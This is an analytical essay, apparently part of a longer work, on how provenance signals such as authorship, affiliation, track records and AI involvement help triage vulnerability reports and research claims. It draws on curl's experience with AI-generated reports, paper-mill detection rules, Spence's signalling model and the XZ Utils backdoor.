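# Provenance Signals for Judging AI-Generated Safety Research and Security Claims

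## What provenance signals are and how to test them

A provenance signal is a fact about where a claim comes from, or how it looks, that people use to guess whether the claim is sound before they check it. A claim is any assertion that its author offers for others to rely on, such as a report of a security hole or a finding in a research paper. It is sound if it holds up when a competent person checks it. Provenance signals include the author's name and employer, the age of the website that hosts the document, the author's score on a reporting platform, and the quality of the prose.

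Readers have always relied on such facts because reading a byline takes a second, while checking a proof may take a week. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have cut the effort of writing something that looks competent to almost nothing, but have reduced the effort of checking it much less.

Software maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, met the problem early. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet that Apple and Microsoft both ship with their operating systems. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), he contrasts the almost unlimited supply of people who can find problems with the small number of overloaded maintainers. He told Computer Weekly in *Vulnerability reports* (2026) that bad reports used to be easy to spot, but the newer ones are long, detailed and plausible, and a maintainer may work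 on one for some time before noticing its inconsistencies. The workload became so heavy that curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a pause that Stenberg counted among the project's best decisions in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a false positive does real harm whenever it uses up scarce expert attention, which in many open-source projects comes out of people's nights and weekends.

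It is less clear how common the problem is outside famous projects. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. Reports with some AI involvement rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but the total stayed roughly level. The surge that Stenberg describes seems to affect security reporting at prominent projects more than bug reporting in general.

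Journal editors, moderators of preprint servers and the safety teams of AI companies are in the same position as the maintainers. Checking a claim can take a safety team even more work, because testing whether a model deceives its users in some setting may require rebuilding the setting and running the model hundreds of times.

### Signals and verification

Verification tests the claim itself, by running the exploit, redoing the calculation or repeating the experiment. Reading a signal means examining something else that tends to go along with soundness. For example, many vulnerability reports come with a reproducer (also called a proof of concept), which is code that should trigger the flaw. Running the reproducer is verification, but noticing that the report has one is only reading a signal. That signal is fallible. In the cases where Liu and colleagues could tell, maintainers rejected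 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.14% of the others. Even a successful run may not show a flaw, because the program may be doing what its documentation warns it will do.

Because of this distinction, even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a reported flaw exists. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, object that text detection and watermarking (hidden marks in a model's output) address where a report came from but not whether it is correct. Stenberg applies similar reasoning to people. Most of curl's reporters are strangers with pseudonyms, and he holds that their age, experience and employer do not matter, only whether the problem is real and how serious it is. That is surely the right rule for the final verdict, but it does not help with triage, the earlier decision about which claims get expert attention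 and in what order. Triage has to rest on something that takes less work than reaching the verdict.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked a closely related question about how a novice can justifiably trust one of two specialists who contradict each other. He traced it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. A novice in Goldman's sense is someone who can't become an expert before the judgement is due, because of time, cost or ability. A curl maintainer with ten minutes for a report that needs a day is therefore a novice about that report, despite knowing curl very well.

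Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments experts give for their own views and against their rivals'; agreement from other experts; third-party appraisals of their expertise, including formal credentials; their interests and biases; and their track records.

The arguments are of limited help to a novice because most of their premises are esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the novice can sometimes see how the dispute goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since coached witnesses give them too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, and anyone can now use a language model to produce the written equivalent.

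For agreement Goldman gives a proof. Let X and Y be two experts who both assert H. How strongly their joint assertion supports H depends on the product

When two sources, X and Y, both assert a claim H, the combined strength of their evidence for H is the likelihood ratio [P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)]. The first factor compares how likely X is to assert H if H is true with how likely X is to assert it if H is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y, given that X asserts H. If Y is equally likely to repeat X's claim whether or not H is true, the second factor is 1 and Y's assertion adds no evidence.

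If Y is as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y follows X only four times in ten in both cases. Likewise, five people who give the same code to the same model and submit the same finding may provide no more evidence than one person would. Credentials share part of this weakness because, in Goldman's account, a credential is itself a form of agreement between the candidate and the authorities who certify them.

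Studies' conclusions can vary with their sponsors' interests. A 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs reportedly found that 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The difference is large, but it does not show which studies were wrong. Companies may simply pay for research on drugs that already look good.

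Track records come last on Goldman's list, and he thinks they may be the best source. Novices can use them because anyone can later check some claims that only experts could judge at first. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on that date. The same goes for a repair that works, or a reported flaw that the maintainers fix and publish. Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally have such a record.

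All five sources concern the expert more than the question at issue. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of this approach, describes the alternative, which is to try to assess the issue oneself. Goldman sets that option aside because his novice, by definition, would do it badly. In triage, checking a claim directly is still possible but takes effort, so a provenance signal is worth using only if it has some advantage over just checking.

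### When an argument screens off its author

Suppose someone does check the argument, all of it. The author's standing should then drop out of the judgement:

P(sound | argument, author) = P(sound | argument).

Statisticians say that the argument screens off the author, meaning that once a reader has the argument, knowing who made it adds no further evidence. An expert's belief is informative because the facts leave evidence, which persuades people who are good at judging it. A reader who has that evidence no longer needs the expert's belief. For example, a formal proof that a computer has checked line by line is equally strong evidence whether a schoolchild or a professor wrote it, provided that it proves what its author says it proves. The reverse does not hold, because a reader who knows that a professor wrote the proof can still learn a lot from the proof itself.

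The equation holds only when the reader has evaluated the argument completely, and readers often cannot do this. Some lack the skill or time. Ding and colleagues describe AI-written reports that trace an attack through several functions along a path that does not exist in the program, which a reader can discover only by checking the path in the code. Other arguments rely on testimony. If a safety paper reports that a model lied in 43 of 50 runs, a careful reader can judge what follows from that result but not whether the runs took place, so the author's honesty matters until someone repeats them. An argument can also be correct in what it includes but leave out contrary evidence, such as thirty other settings in which the model told the truth. An experienced author is more likely to know of such evidence, and one with a reputation to lose may be more likely to mention it.

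### What a flag is worth

Testing a signal requires a few quantities. A flag is the signal's verdict that a claim deserves suspicion.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Base rate (b) | Share of incoming claims that are unsound, before anyone reads a signal |
| Sensitivity (s) | Share of unsound claims that the signal flags |
| False-alarm rate (f) | Share of sound claims that the signal flags |
| Likelihood ratio (s ÷ f) | How many times likelier a flag is on an unsound claim than on a sound one |
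| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are in fact unsound |

Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 19 that a claim is unsound are the same thing as a probability of 5%. After a flag,

odds that the claim is unsound = b ÷ (1 − b) × s ÷ f,

and if the signal raises no flag, the multiplier is (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f) instead. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, which makes the signal worthless however often it fires.

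A hypothetical signal that flags 80% of unsound claims and 10% of sound ones has a respectable likelihood ratio of 8. In this example, a reviewer applies it to two queues of 1,000 claims each.

| | Queue with 5% unsound | Queue with 95% unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound claims flagged | 40 of 50 | 760 of 950 |
| Sound claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 5 of 50 |
| Precision | 40 of 135 (29.6%) | 760 of 765 (99.3%) |
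| Sound claims among the unflagged | 855 of 865 (98.8%) | 45 of 235 (19.1%) |

In the mostly sound queue, a reviewer who discards every flagged claim loses 95 sound claims to remove 40 unsound ones. In the mostly unsound queue, the flags are almost always right and the reviewer loses only 5 sound claims, but those are a tenth of all the sound claims there. Discarding the flagged claims raises the chance that the next claim the reviewer opens is sound from 5% to 19%. This is a real gain, but four-fifths of the remaining claims are still unsound.

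Precision alone is therefore a poor measure of a signal. In the second queue, a rule that flagged every claim would have a precision of 95% but a likelihood ratio of 1. Precision measured in one queue also doesn't carry over to another, or even to the same queue some months later. Liu and colleagues note that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at curl rose from below 5% to around 16% by April 2026. If 16% of claims were sound instead of 5%, the same invented signal would leave an unflagged pile that is 46% sound.

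Most real signals are weaker than the invented one. Liu and colleagues found that, among bug reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, 60.33% of those with highly complete information were valid, compared with 38.14% of those with poor information. The odds of being valid were therefore about 2.5 times as high for the better-documented reports. The same ratio for the invented signal, comparing unflagged with flagged cases, is 36.

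### Where the labels come from

Every number above depends on knowing which claims were unsound. In practice, researchers use labels that institutions have already attached, and these labels measure different things. "Confirmed", on a vulnerability report, means that the maintainers accept the flaw as a security problem. "Retracted" means that a journal has withdrawn a paper, which happens only if somebody noticed a fault and pursued it, and sometimes for reasons unrelated to whether the findings are true. "Blocklisted" means that the keeper of some list has found a website and judged it harmful, so a new fraudulent site counts as clean until then. "Replicated" means that a second study gave a similar result, but that study can fail to reproduce a sound finding because it was too small, or reproduce an unsound one because it shares a mistake with the first.

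The definition of "sound" can greatly change a signal's measured precision. In November 2026, curl received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source code for flaws. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. If sound means "a confirmed vulnerability", 89% of the batch was unsound. If it means "a real defect in the code", 9% was. Assuming that the invented signal kept the same rates under both definitions, which it might not, its precision would be 98% under the first and 44% under the second.

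Whether a report counts as a confirmed vulnerability can also change. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg reported confirming a vulnerability and then retracting the confirmation because it was "just a bug". By November, curl had deliberately tightened its criteria for the lowest severity grade. Under the procedure in *Scrutinize our assessments*, anyone with a convincing objection can get a grade reassessed. Confirmation rates from the spring and autumn are therefore not quite comparable.

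Many claims never get a label. Liu and colleagues classified reports as valid, invalid or uncertain based on maintainers' replies, and 62.37% of the reports of AI-discovered bugs stayed uncertain. The way such cases are counted can change a result considerably. In their own trial, they submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs, and maintainers accepted 37. That is 69.81% of all the reports, but 94.87% of the 39 that had received a definite verdict. Neither figure gives the share of reports that were sound, because the other 14 were still awaiting a verdict.

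A subtler fault arises when the signal being tested influenced the people who assigned the labels. Suppose a queue contains 500 sound and 500 unsound claims, and a signal flags 30% of each, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it carries no information. Reviewers distrust flagged claims and reject half of the sound ones among them without a proper check, which leaves 75 sound claims labelled "unsound". A researcher who takes the labels at face value will find that the signal flagged 225 of 575 unsound claims (39%) and 75 of 425 sound ones (18%), and will publish a likelihood ratio of 2.2.

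The figures on completeness may have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that incomplete reports risk being dismissed early. If so, part of the gap between 60% and 38% reflects how maintainers treat thin reports rather than whether the bugs were real. A study can avoid this by having competent people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims without seeing the signal. Few studies do so because it takes a lot of the skilled work that signals are meant to save.

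### Why cheap imitation destroys a signal

A signal's sensitivity and false-alarm rate describe how authors behaved during the study, and both can change as authors respond to incentives. The standard account of which signals remain useful when this happens comes from economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability before hiring. Spence used "indices" for attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age, and "signals" for those they can change with time, effort or money, such as education. Most provenance signals are also signals in Spence's sense, because anyone can rewrite a paragraph, and anyone with patience or money can acquire an old account.

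In Spence's example there are two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A level y of education costs a worker in the less productive group y and a worker in the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y*, and 1 to everybody else. Less productive workers will not get the education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this model does not make anyone more productive. The separation depends on the difference in cost, because if education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

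A signal attached to a claim separates sound authors from unsound ones only while showing it costs sound authors less than the reward they can expect, and costs unsound authors more. Consider a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, with a prize of $500. Its reviewers open only those reports that name the right functions and trace the data through them. A sound author has an 80% chance of the prize, worth $400, and needs only $60 worth of time for the write-up, having already found the path. An unsound author wins only when a reviewer makes a mistake. If that happens one time in ten, the expected reward is $50, but faking a convincing trace would take $200 worth of effort studying the code, so only sound authors have reason to write one. Once a model can produce a convincing trace for $1, an unsound author can spend $1 to gain $50 on average, and can do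 this repeatedly. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Computer Weekly that bounties paid people for effort and skill, and that AI tools have undermined the assumption that finding bugs takes either.

Suppose the flag in the two-queue example is the absence of such a trace, and that 80% of unsound reports and 10% of sound ones lack it. The flag's likelihood ratio falls as more authors whose unsound reports lacked a trace begin to generate one.

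| Share of those authors who imitate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Sound share of unflagged claims (95% unsound queue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 19.1% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 | 7.3% |
| 75% | 20% | 10% | 2 | 5.6% |
| 87.5% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 5.0% |

In the last row, the unflagged pile has the same proportion of unsound work as the queue it came from. If imitation becomes more common and sound authors don't produce careful-looking traces more often, the ratio drops below 1 and such a trace becomes grounds for suspicion.

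Reviewers may be slow to notice that their beliefs about a signal are wrong. In Spence's model, employers correct their beliefs as they see how each hire performs. But Spence notes in a footnote that if some kinds of applicant never enter the market, employers get no data that could contradict their beliefs about them. Similarly, if a triage rule deliberately discards flagged claims unread, reviewers get no data on whether those claims were sound.

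The best measurements of such a collapse come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, measuring how closely each application fitted the job post and how long the applicant spent on it. Before language models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to pay for tailoring because better-tailored applications tended to reflect more effort, and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and Galdin and Silbert observed that it no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the work. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had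 even taken less effort. In a simulation of the earlier market without the signal, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after a cover-letter tool became available. Callbacks reflect employers' beliefs, so this finding is more about trust in the signal than its accuracy, but the two studies' results agree in direction. A similar change seems to be partly under way in vulnerability reports. When Liu and colleagues compared reports within the same project and quarter, those with AI involvement were 8.72 percentage points more likely to be highly complete but no more likely to be valid. Completeness still correlates with validity in the corpus as a whole, where 97.5% of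 the reports show no sign of AI.

When cover letters stopped helping, the employers Cui and colleagues studied turned to applicants' work histories. This is a natural response and consistent with Goldman's views, but work histories may not replace the information the employers lost. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer could observe about a worker apart from the application, including reputation on the platform, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

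## Author identity, affiliation and track record

Like the employers on Freelancer.com, editors and maintainers can look at who authors are instead of what they write. An author's employer, country and past work are harder to change than a paragraph, and a reader can look most of them up in a minute. Biomedicine has an unusually well-documented attempt to use such facts to flag suspect papers. Its journals have to deal with paper mills, businesses that fabricate research papers and sell authorship to people who need publications.

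### A points rule for paper-mill papers

Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, wanted a rule that editors could apply quickly and without specialist knowledge. An experienced editor first judged 44 of 215 neurology articles suspicious. The team then sent a questionnaire to their authors, and to those of 48 unsuspicious articles, asking how they had produced the work and whether they would supply the original data. Only one of the 44 answered the question about data, compared with 46 of the 48. The suspicious papers tended to have a corresponding author with a private email address, a hospital affiliation and no co-author abroad.

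The final rule drops the foreign co-author and adds up points for other features.

| Feature of the paper | Points |
|---|---|
| The corresponding author uses a private email address | +1 |
| The affiliation is a hospital | +1 |
| The country has 20 or more retractions marked "paper mill" in the Retraction Watch database | +1 |
| The institution has published 200 papers or fewer in its history | +1 |
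| The institution has published more than 1,000 papers | −1 |
| There are no co-authors, or more than 15 | −1 |

The rule flags papers that score more than 2. Seven countries qualified for the country point: China (2,463 such retractions), Russia (63), Iran (47), India (41), Pakistan (24), Iraq (22) and Saudi Arabia (20).

Suppose three doctors at a small hospital in Lahore submit a paper from a hospital email account. The rule ignores the paper's content and adds one point each for the hospital, the country and the size of the institution, so it flags them. Three doctors at an equally small hospital in Lyon would score 2 with the same manuscript and pass. A doctor at a large Beijing hospital who writes from a private address would also pass, because the hospital's long publication list takes a point off.

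To test the rule, the team compared 400 known fakes with 400 papers that they presumed to be genuine. The fakes were 100 retractions marked "paper mill", 100 papers with plagiarised images, 100 papers that reported fake gene sequences and 100 retractions from a single journal. The rule flagged 94% of the fakes and 11.5% of the presumed genuine papers, a likelihood ratio of about 8.

Some separate evidence supports the high sensitivity. A paper mill in Guangzhou offered Sabel, who edits a neurology journal, money to publish its manuscripts. When he played along and asked for samples, the mill sent a list of 98 papers it had helped to publish, and the team's indicators flagged 96 of them. This is a good test because nobody had to detect the fakes first. However, they all came from one business in one country, and the list can't be used to measure false alarms.

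### From flagged papers to fake ones

The team then applied the rule to 1,000 papers from 2023 and flagged 16.3% of them. Some of those flags were false alarms. If p is the share of papers that are fake, the flagged share is made up of the fakes that the rule catches and the genuine papers that it flags by mistake:

0.163 = 0.94p + 0.115(1 − p),

which gives p = (0.163 − 0.115) ÷ (0.94 − 0.115) = 0.058, or 5.8%.

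Out of 1,000 papers, then, 58 would be fake, and the rule would catch about 55 of them. It would also flag about 108 of the 942 genuine papers, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject about two genuine papers for each fake one. Sabel and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for choosing papers to examine further, and say that a flag proves nothing about a particular paper. They also multiply 5.8% by the 1.86 million biomedical papers published in 2023 to estimate roughly 107,800 fakes a year, about 19 times the number of biomedical retractions.

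That estimate is much less reliable than the arithmetic makes it look. It depends on the difference between 16.3% and 11.5%, so a small error in the false-alarm rate would change the estimate a lot.

| False-alarm rate, if it were | Share of all papers that are fake | Share of flagged papers that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.7% | 56% |
| 11.5% (as measured) | 5.8% | 34% |
| 15% | 1.6% | 9% |
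| 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

There is reason to doubt that the samples were representative. Even if they were, they are so small that the true share of fake papers could be anywhere from about 1% to about 11%.

### Why the choice of genuine papers matters so much

For each known fake, the researchers searched PubMed for its keywords and took the first result from 2000 or 2010 as a presumed genuine control. Paper mills were rarer then, so the controls are more likely to be genuine. But an editor has to tell fakes from today's genuine papers, whose authors may look quite different.

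The study's May 2023 preprint shows how much this can matter. It used a simpler rule, flagging any paper that combined a private email address with a hospital affiliation. Its control for each fake was the nearest neighbouring article in the same journal. The published study applied the same simple rule to the old papers.

| Controls for the email-and-hospital rule | Fakes flagged | Controls flagged | Likelihood ratio |
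|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring articles in the same journals | 86% | 44% | 2 |
| Papers from 2010 | 85% | 8% | 11 |
| Papers from 2000 | 85% | 1% | 85 |

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience journal retracts 13 papers at once* quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom on the 44%: "That's not a detector, it's a coin flip." This is a little unfair, since the rule flagged fakes about twice as often as genuine papers, and a coin would flag both equally often. But a likelihood ratio of 2 is far below 85, even though the rule was the same in every row.

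Two things could explain the difference. The journals that paper mills favour probably also publish many honest hospital doctors who use private addresses, and such authors may have been rare in 2000. Or some of the neighbouring articles were undetected fakes, so flagging them was correct. The second explanation is unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the rule's real false-alarm rate in those journals were 8%, about 46% of the neighbouring articles would have to be fake. A mill might produce that share of one journal's articles, but it is hard to believe that this happened in all of them.

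The points rule flags only 16.3% of all biomedical papers, so its false-alarm rate across biomedicine must be far below 44%. But the rate could well be 14% or 15%, which would reduce the 5.8% estimate to between 1% and 3%.

Sabel told The Transmitter that he never meant to build something editors could use to conclude that a paper is surely fake, and that a flag should only lead to additional scrutiny. He spent more than a year doing that scrutiny by hand for the papers behind the 13 retractions in the article's title, which were from his own journal.

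### Scoring authors by their country

The country point is the most contentious part of the rule, but it would be wrong to dismiss the correlation as mere prejudice, because promotion rules produce it. Beijing's health authorities, for example, require hospital doctors to publish a fixed number of first-author papers before they can be promoted. James Heathers, who investigates scientific misconduct, told The Transmitter that doctors already working 18-hour days have no time for a laboratory. Buying a paper is one way to meet the requirement. Governments can change these rules, and in February 2020 China's science ministry discouraged institutions from paying for papers in prestigious journals.

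In the samples from 2020 and 2023, Sabel and colleagues flagged 54.2% of the papers from India and 38.7% of those from China, compared with 0.4% from the United States and none from France or Canada. If the overall false-alarm rate of 11.5% applied to honest authors in India, more than half of all Indian papers would have to be fake. More plausibly, honest authors in India are flagged far more often than that. If so, the overall rate greatly understates the risk of a false flag for an honest doctor in Chennai and overstates it for one in Toronto.

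A country point also can't help an editor choose between two papers from the same country. It only makes both easier to flag, since an author in a listed country needs two of the other three points and an author elsewhere needs all three.

The threshold is a count of retractions that isn't adjusted for how many papers a country publishes, so large countries are more likely to cross it. Saudi Arabia is on the list with exactly 20 retractions, so one fewer would lower every Saudi author's score by a point. The list may also partly sustain itself, because editors who look harder at papers from listed countries will find and retract more fakes there, which keeps those countries on the list, while a paper mill's customers in Germany or the United States attract less attention.

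The test could not reveal that last problem. Sabel and colleagues cite a figure that 96.8% of paper-mill retractions come from China, so the rule's 94% sensitivity mostly reflects how well it catches fake papers from there. Its sensitivity to fakes from other countries is unknown.

Mills can also adapt. A mill's customer can't easily change country, which makes country an index in Spence's sense, but can easily change email address, and Sabel and colleagues note that some mills already use fake institutional ones. A mill could also list sixteen co-authors. An honest doctor whose hospital provides no email account has fewer ways to adapt.

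### Track records and replication

Unlike an affiliation, a track record gives some information about how an author's earlier work turned out, which is why Goldman thought it might be the best evidence a novice can get. This can be tested on a large scale in psychology, where researchers have repeated several hundred published studies to see whether the results hold up.

A few hundred studies are too few to compare many kinds of author, so Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine-learning model to cover more. They trained it on the texts of studies that others had tried to replicate, then used it to estimate the chance of replication for each of 14,126 papers, nearly everything six leading psychology journals had published in twenty years.

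Papers by authors with more publications and citations got higher estimates. The prestige of the author's university and the paper's own citation count made no difference. Papers covered by the media got lower estimates. If these results are right, a reader choosing between two papers should look at the authors' previous work and ignore their university's prestige, though busy readers tend to do roughly the opposite.

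However, the outcome in this study is the model's estimate, and nobody has tried to replicate most of the 14,126 papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, obtained the training data and found that 37 of the 388 entries were duplicates and that three papers had contradictory labels. Duplicates can inflate a model's measured accuracy, because the same paper may appear in both the training and test data. They seem to have had little effect here, since Mottelson and Kontogiorgos predicted 70% of the studies correctly after removing the faulty entries and adjusting the method, compared with 68% in the original.

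More damagingly, they found that the model's estimates also followed features of language with no obvious connection to whether a result is true. Papers with more nouns scored higher, and papers that named more people, places and organisations scored lower, with a correlation of −0.45. Of the 220 linguistic features they tried, 75 were correlated with the estimates, but only five remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

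This matters especially for the result about track records, because experienced authors may write in a way that the model has learned to associate with replication. Part of the apparent link between an author's record and the truth of their findings would then be a link between the record and a prose style, which anyone can get from a language model. The result about university prestige has a similar weakness, since prestige could affect actual replication without affecting the model's estimates. The study gives some support for weighting track records more heavily than university prestige, but I would not expect it to yield a precise likelihood ratio.

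### What reviewers do with a famous name

Reviewers give an author's name a great deal of weight, whatever it is worth as evidence. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance manuscript, written by Vernon Smith, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, who was early in his career. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

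| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

The odds of rejection were about six times as high under the unknown name as under the famous one. The reviewers all had the same manuscript, so its quality can't explain the difference.

Reviewers are there to evaluate the argument, and their verdict is supposed to add something to what an editor can already learn from the byline. If the author's name has largely determined the verdict, the editor ends up counting the same evidence twice. This is a problem even if the reviewers could not check everything and a Nobel laureate has presumably been right about economics more often than most people.

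Favoring famous authors also distorts their track records, because their papers get through review more easily and later readers take the extra publications as a sign of reliability. The best track records consist of outcomes that do not depend on the author's name, such as a fix that works or an experiment that an unconnected researcher has repeated.

### A record built in order to be betrayed

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful improvements. Lasse Collin was maintaining it more or less alone, and in 2022 several otherwise unknown accounts complained about the slow pace and pressed him to share the work. By then Jia Tan was an obvious candidate, and later became a co-maintainer and published releases.

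In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor. On some systems it would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Parts of the malicious code were in files that looked like test data, and a script needed to activate it was in the release package but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor a few weeks later while investigating why his logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the release had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

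Jia Tan's track record was real. Other people could inspect the contributions and correctly infer from them that Jia Tan was a capable programmer. But they could not infer that Jia Tan would keep behaving the same way once the position was worth abusing. A record of past accuracy is evidence about an author's ability, and about their intentions only as long as their incentives stay similar.

Spence's reasoning explains why the attack made sense. Two years of honest work is an absurd price for a $500 bounty, but a modest one for secret access to a large number of servers. The more a project lets trusted contributors do without checks, the more a good record is worth to an attacker, and language models now reduce the cost of producing the useful patches that go into one. For an ordinary vulnerability report this is a minor worry, because the maintainers will test the flaw anyway and the reporter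 gains little by deceiving them. It is a serious one wherever a good record replaces the test. (Scores that platforms compute from such records have further weaknesses of their own.)

### AI tools as authors

Like a person, a program that searches for security flaws can have a track record, and it can build one in an afternoon. By October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports that curl's maintainers had recently received involved AI, so knowing that AI was involved no longer helps them judge a report, though knowing which tool produced it might.

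In April 2026, Anthropic initially withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding flaws. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a report that someone with access to the model sent him on 6 May. The report listed five vulnerabilities that the model itself had labelled "confirmed". Curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. They classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives, because the documentation already described the behaviour.

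OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that produced November's batch of 45 findings, rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg and his colleagues downgraded the medium one to low and accepted four more.

| Curl's verdict | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
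| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Real defects of either kind | 2 (40%) | 41 (91%) |

Mythos did better on confirmed vulnerabilities and OSS Scanner did better on real defects, but neither comparison deserves much confidence. One success in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and curl had raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities in between. The 91% is more informative because it comes from a larger batch and is well above the roughly 59% for ordinary reports. That 59% combines the 43% or so of vulnerability reports to curl that described ordinary bugs earlier in 2026 with the share confirmed as vulnerabilities, which was around 16% in April.

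Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports are of high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. A maintainer can therefore trust what the tool reports about a defect and ignore what it reports about severity. Even with this track record, the reports still need checking, because one of the 45 had the issue exactly backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

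The tool's maker reports a success rate much higher than 11%. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and by 2 November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94.2%. Most of the gap comes from a difference in definition. The firms, which Anthropic engaged, count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even when somebody has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The comparable figure from curl is therefore 91%, which is close to 94.2%. It would be a serious mistake to read 94.2% as the chance that a maintainer would accept a finding as a vulnerability.

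Reports under the same company's name can also differ in whether a person has reviewed them. Anthropic writes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand. Its *OSS Scanner* page offers projects the option of receiving findings without any human review, which curl had signed up for. So a maintainer who sees "Anthropic" on a report needs to know whether a person has reproduced the flaw. It would also help to know which model the scanner uses, but Stenberg does not think the company discloses this. The company could also change the model without renaming the scanner, so the scanner's abilities could change overnight, which a human author's rarely do.

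Comparing tools is also difficult because they do not search the same code. Before Mythos was run on curl, the maintainers had used three other AI tools, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, and had merged between two and three hundred fixes as a result. Stenberg points out that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. A later tool may therefore have a poor record because earlier tools worked well.

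For the same reason, one tool's failure to find vulnerabilities is weak evidence that code is safe. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days, as Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE sells its tool, so it has a reason to advertise this. But the claim does not depend on the company's word, because all six are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where the curl project assigns its own entries.

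An average can also hide the most important report. In September 2026 Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. They rated it high severity, which they had done only twice since 2021. If they put all the scanner's reports at the back of the queue because of November's 11%, the next report this serious would go there too.

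## Reputation scores, stars and citation counts

Few maintainers have time to look up how a stranger's past reports turned out. HackerOne, a platform through which companies and open-source projects receive vulnerability reports, summarises each reporter's record as a score. It launched its first score in October 2014. According to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, 19% of reports to the average programme on the platform were valid at the time, and Facebook's security team was reading more than 20 invalid reports for each valid one.

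### How HackerOne keeps score

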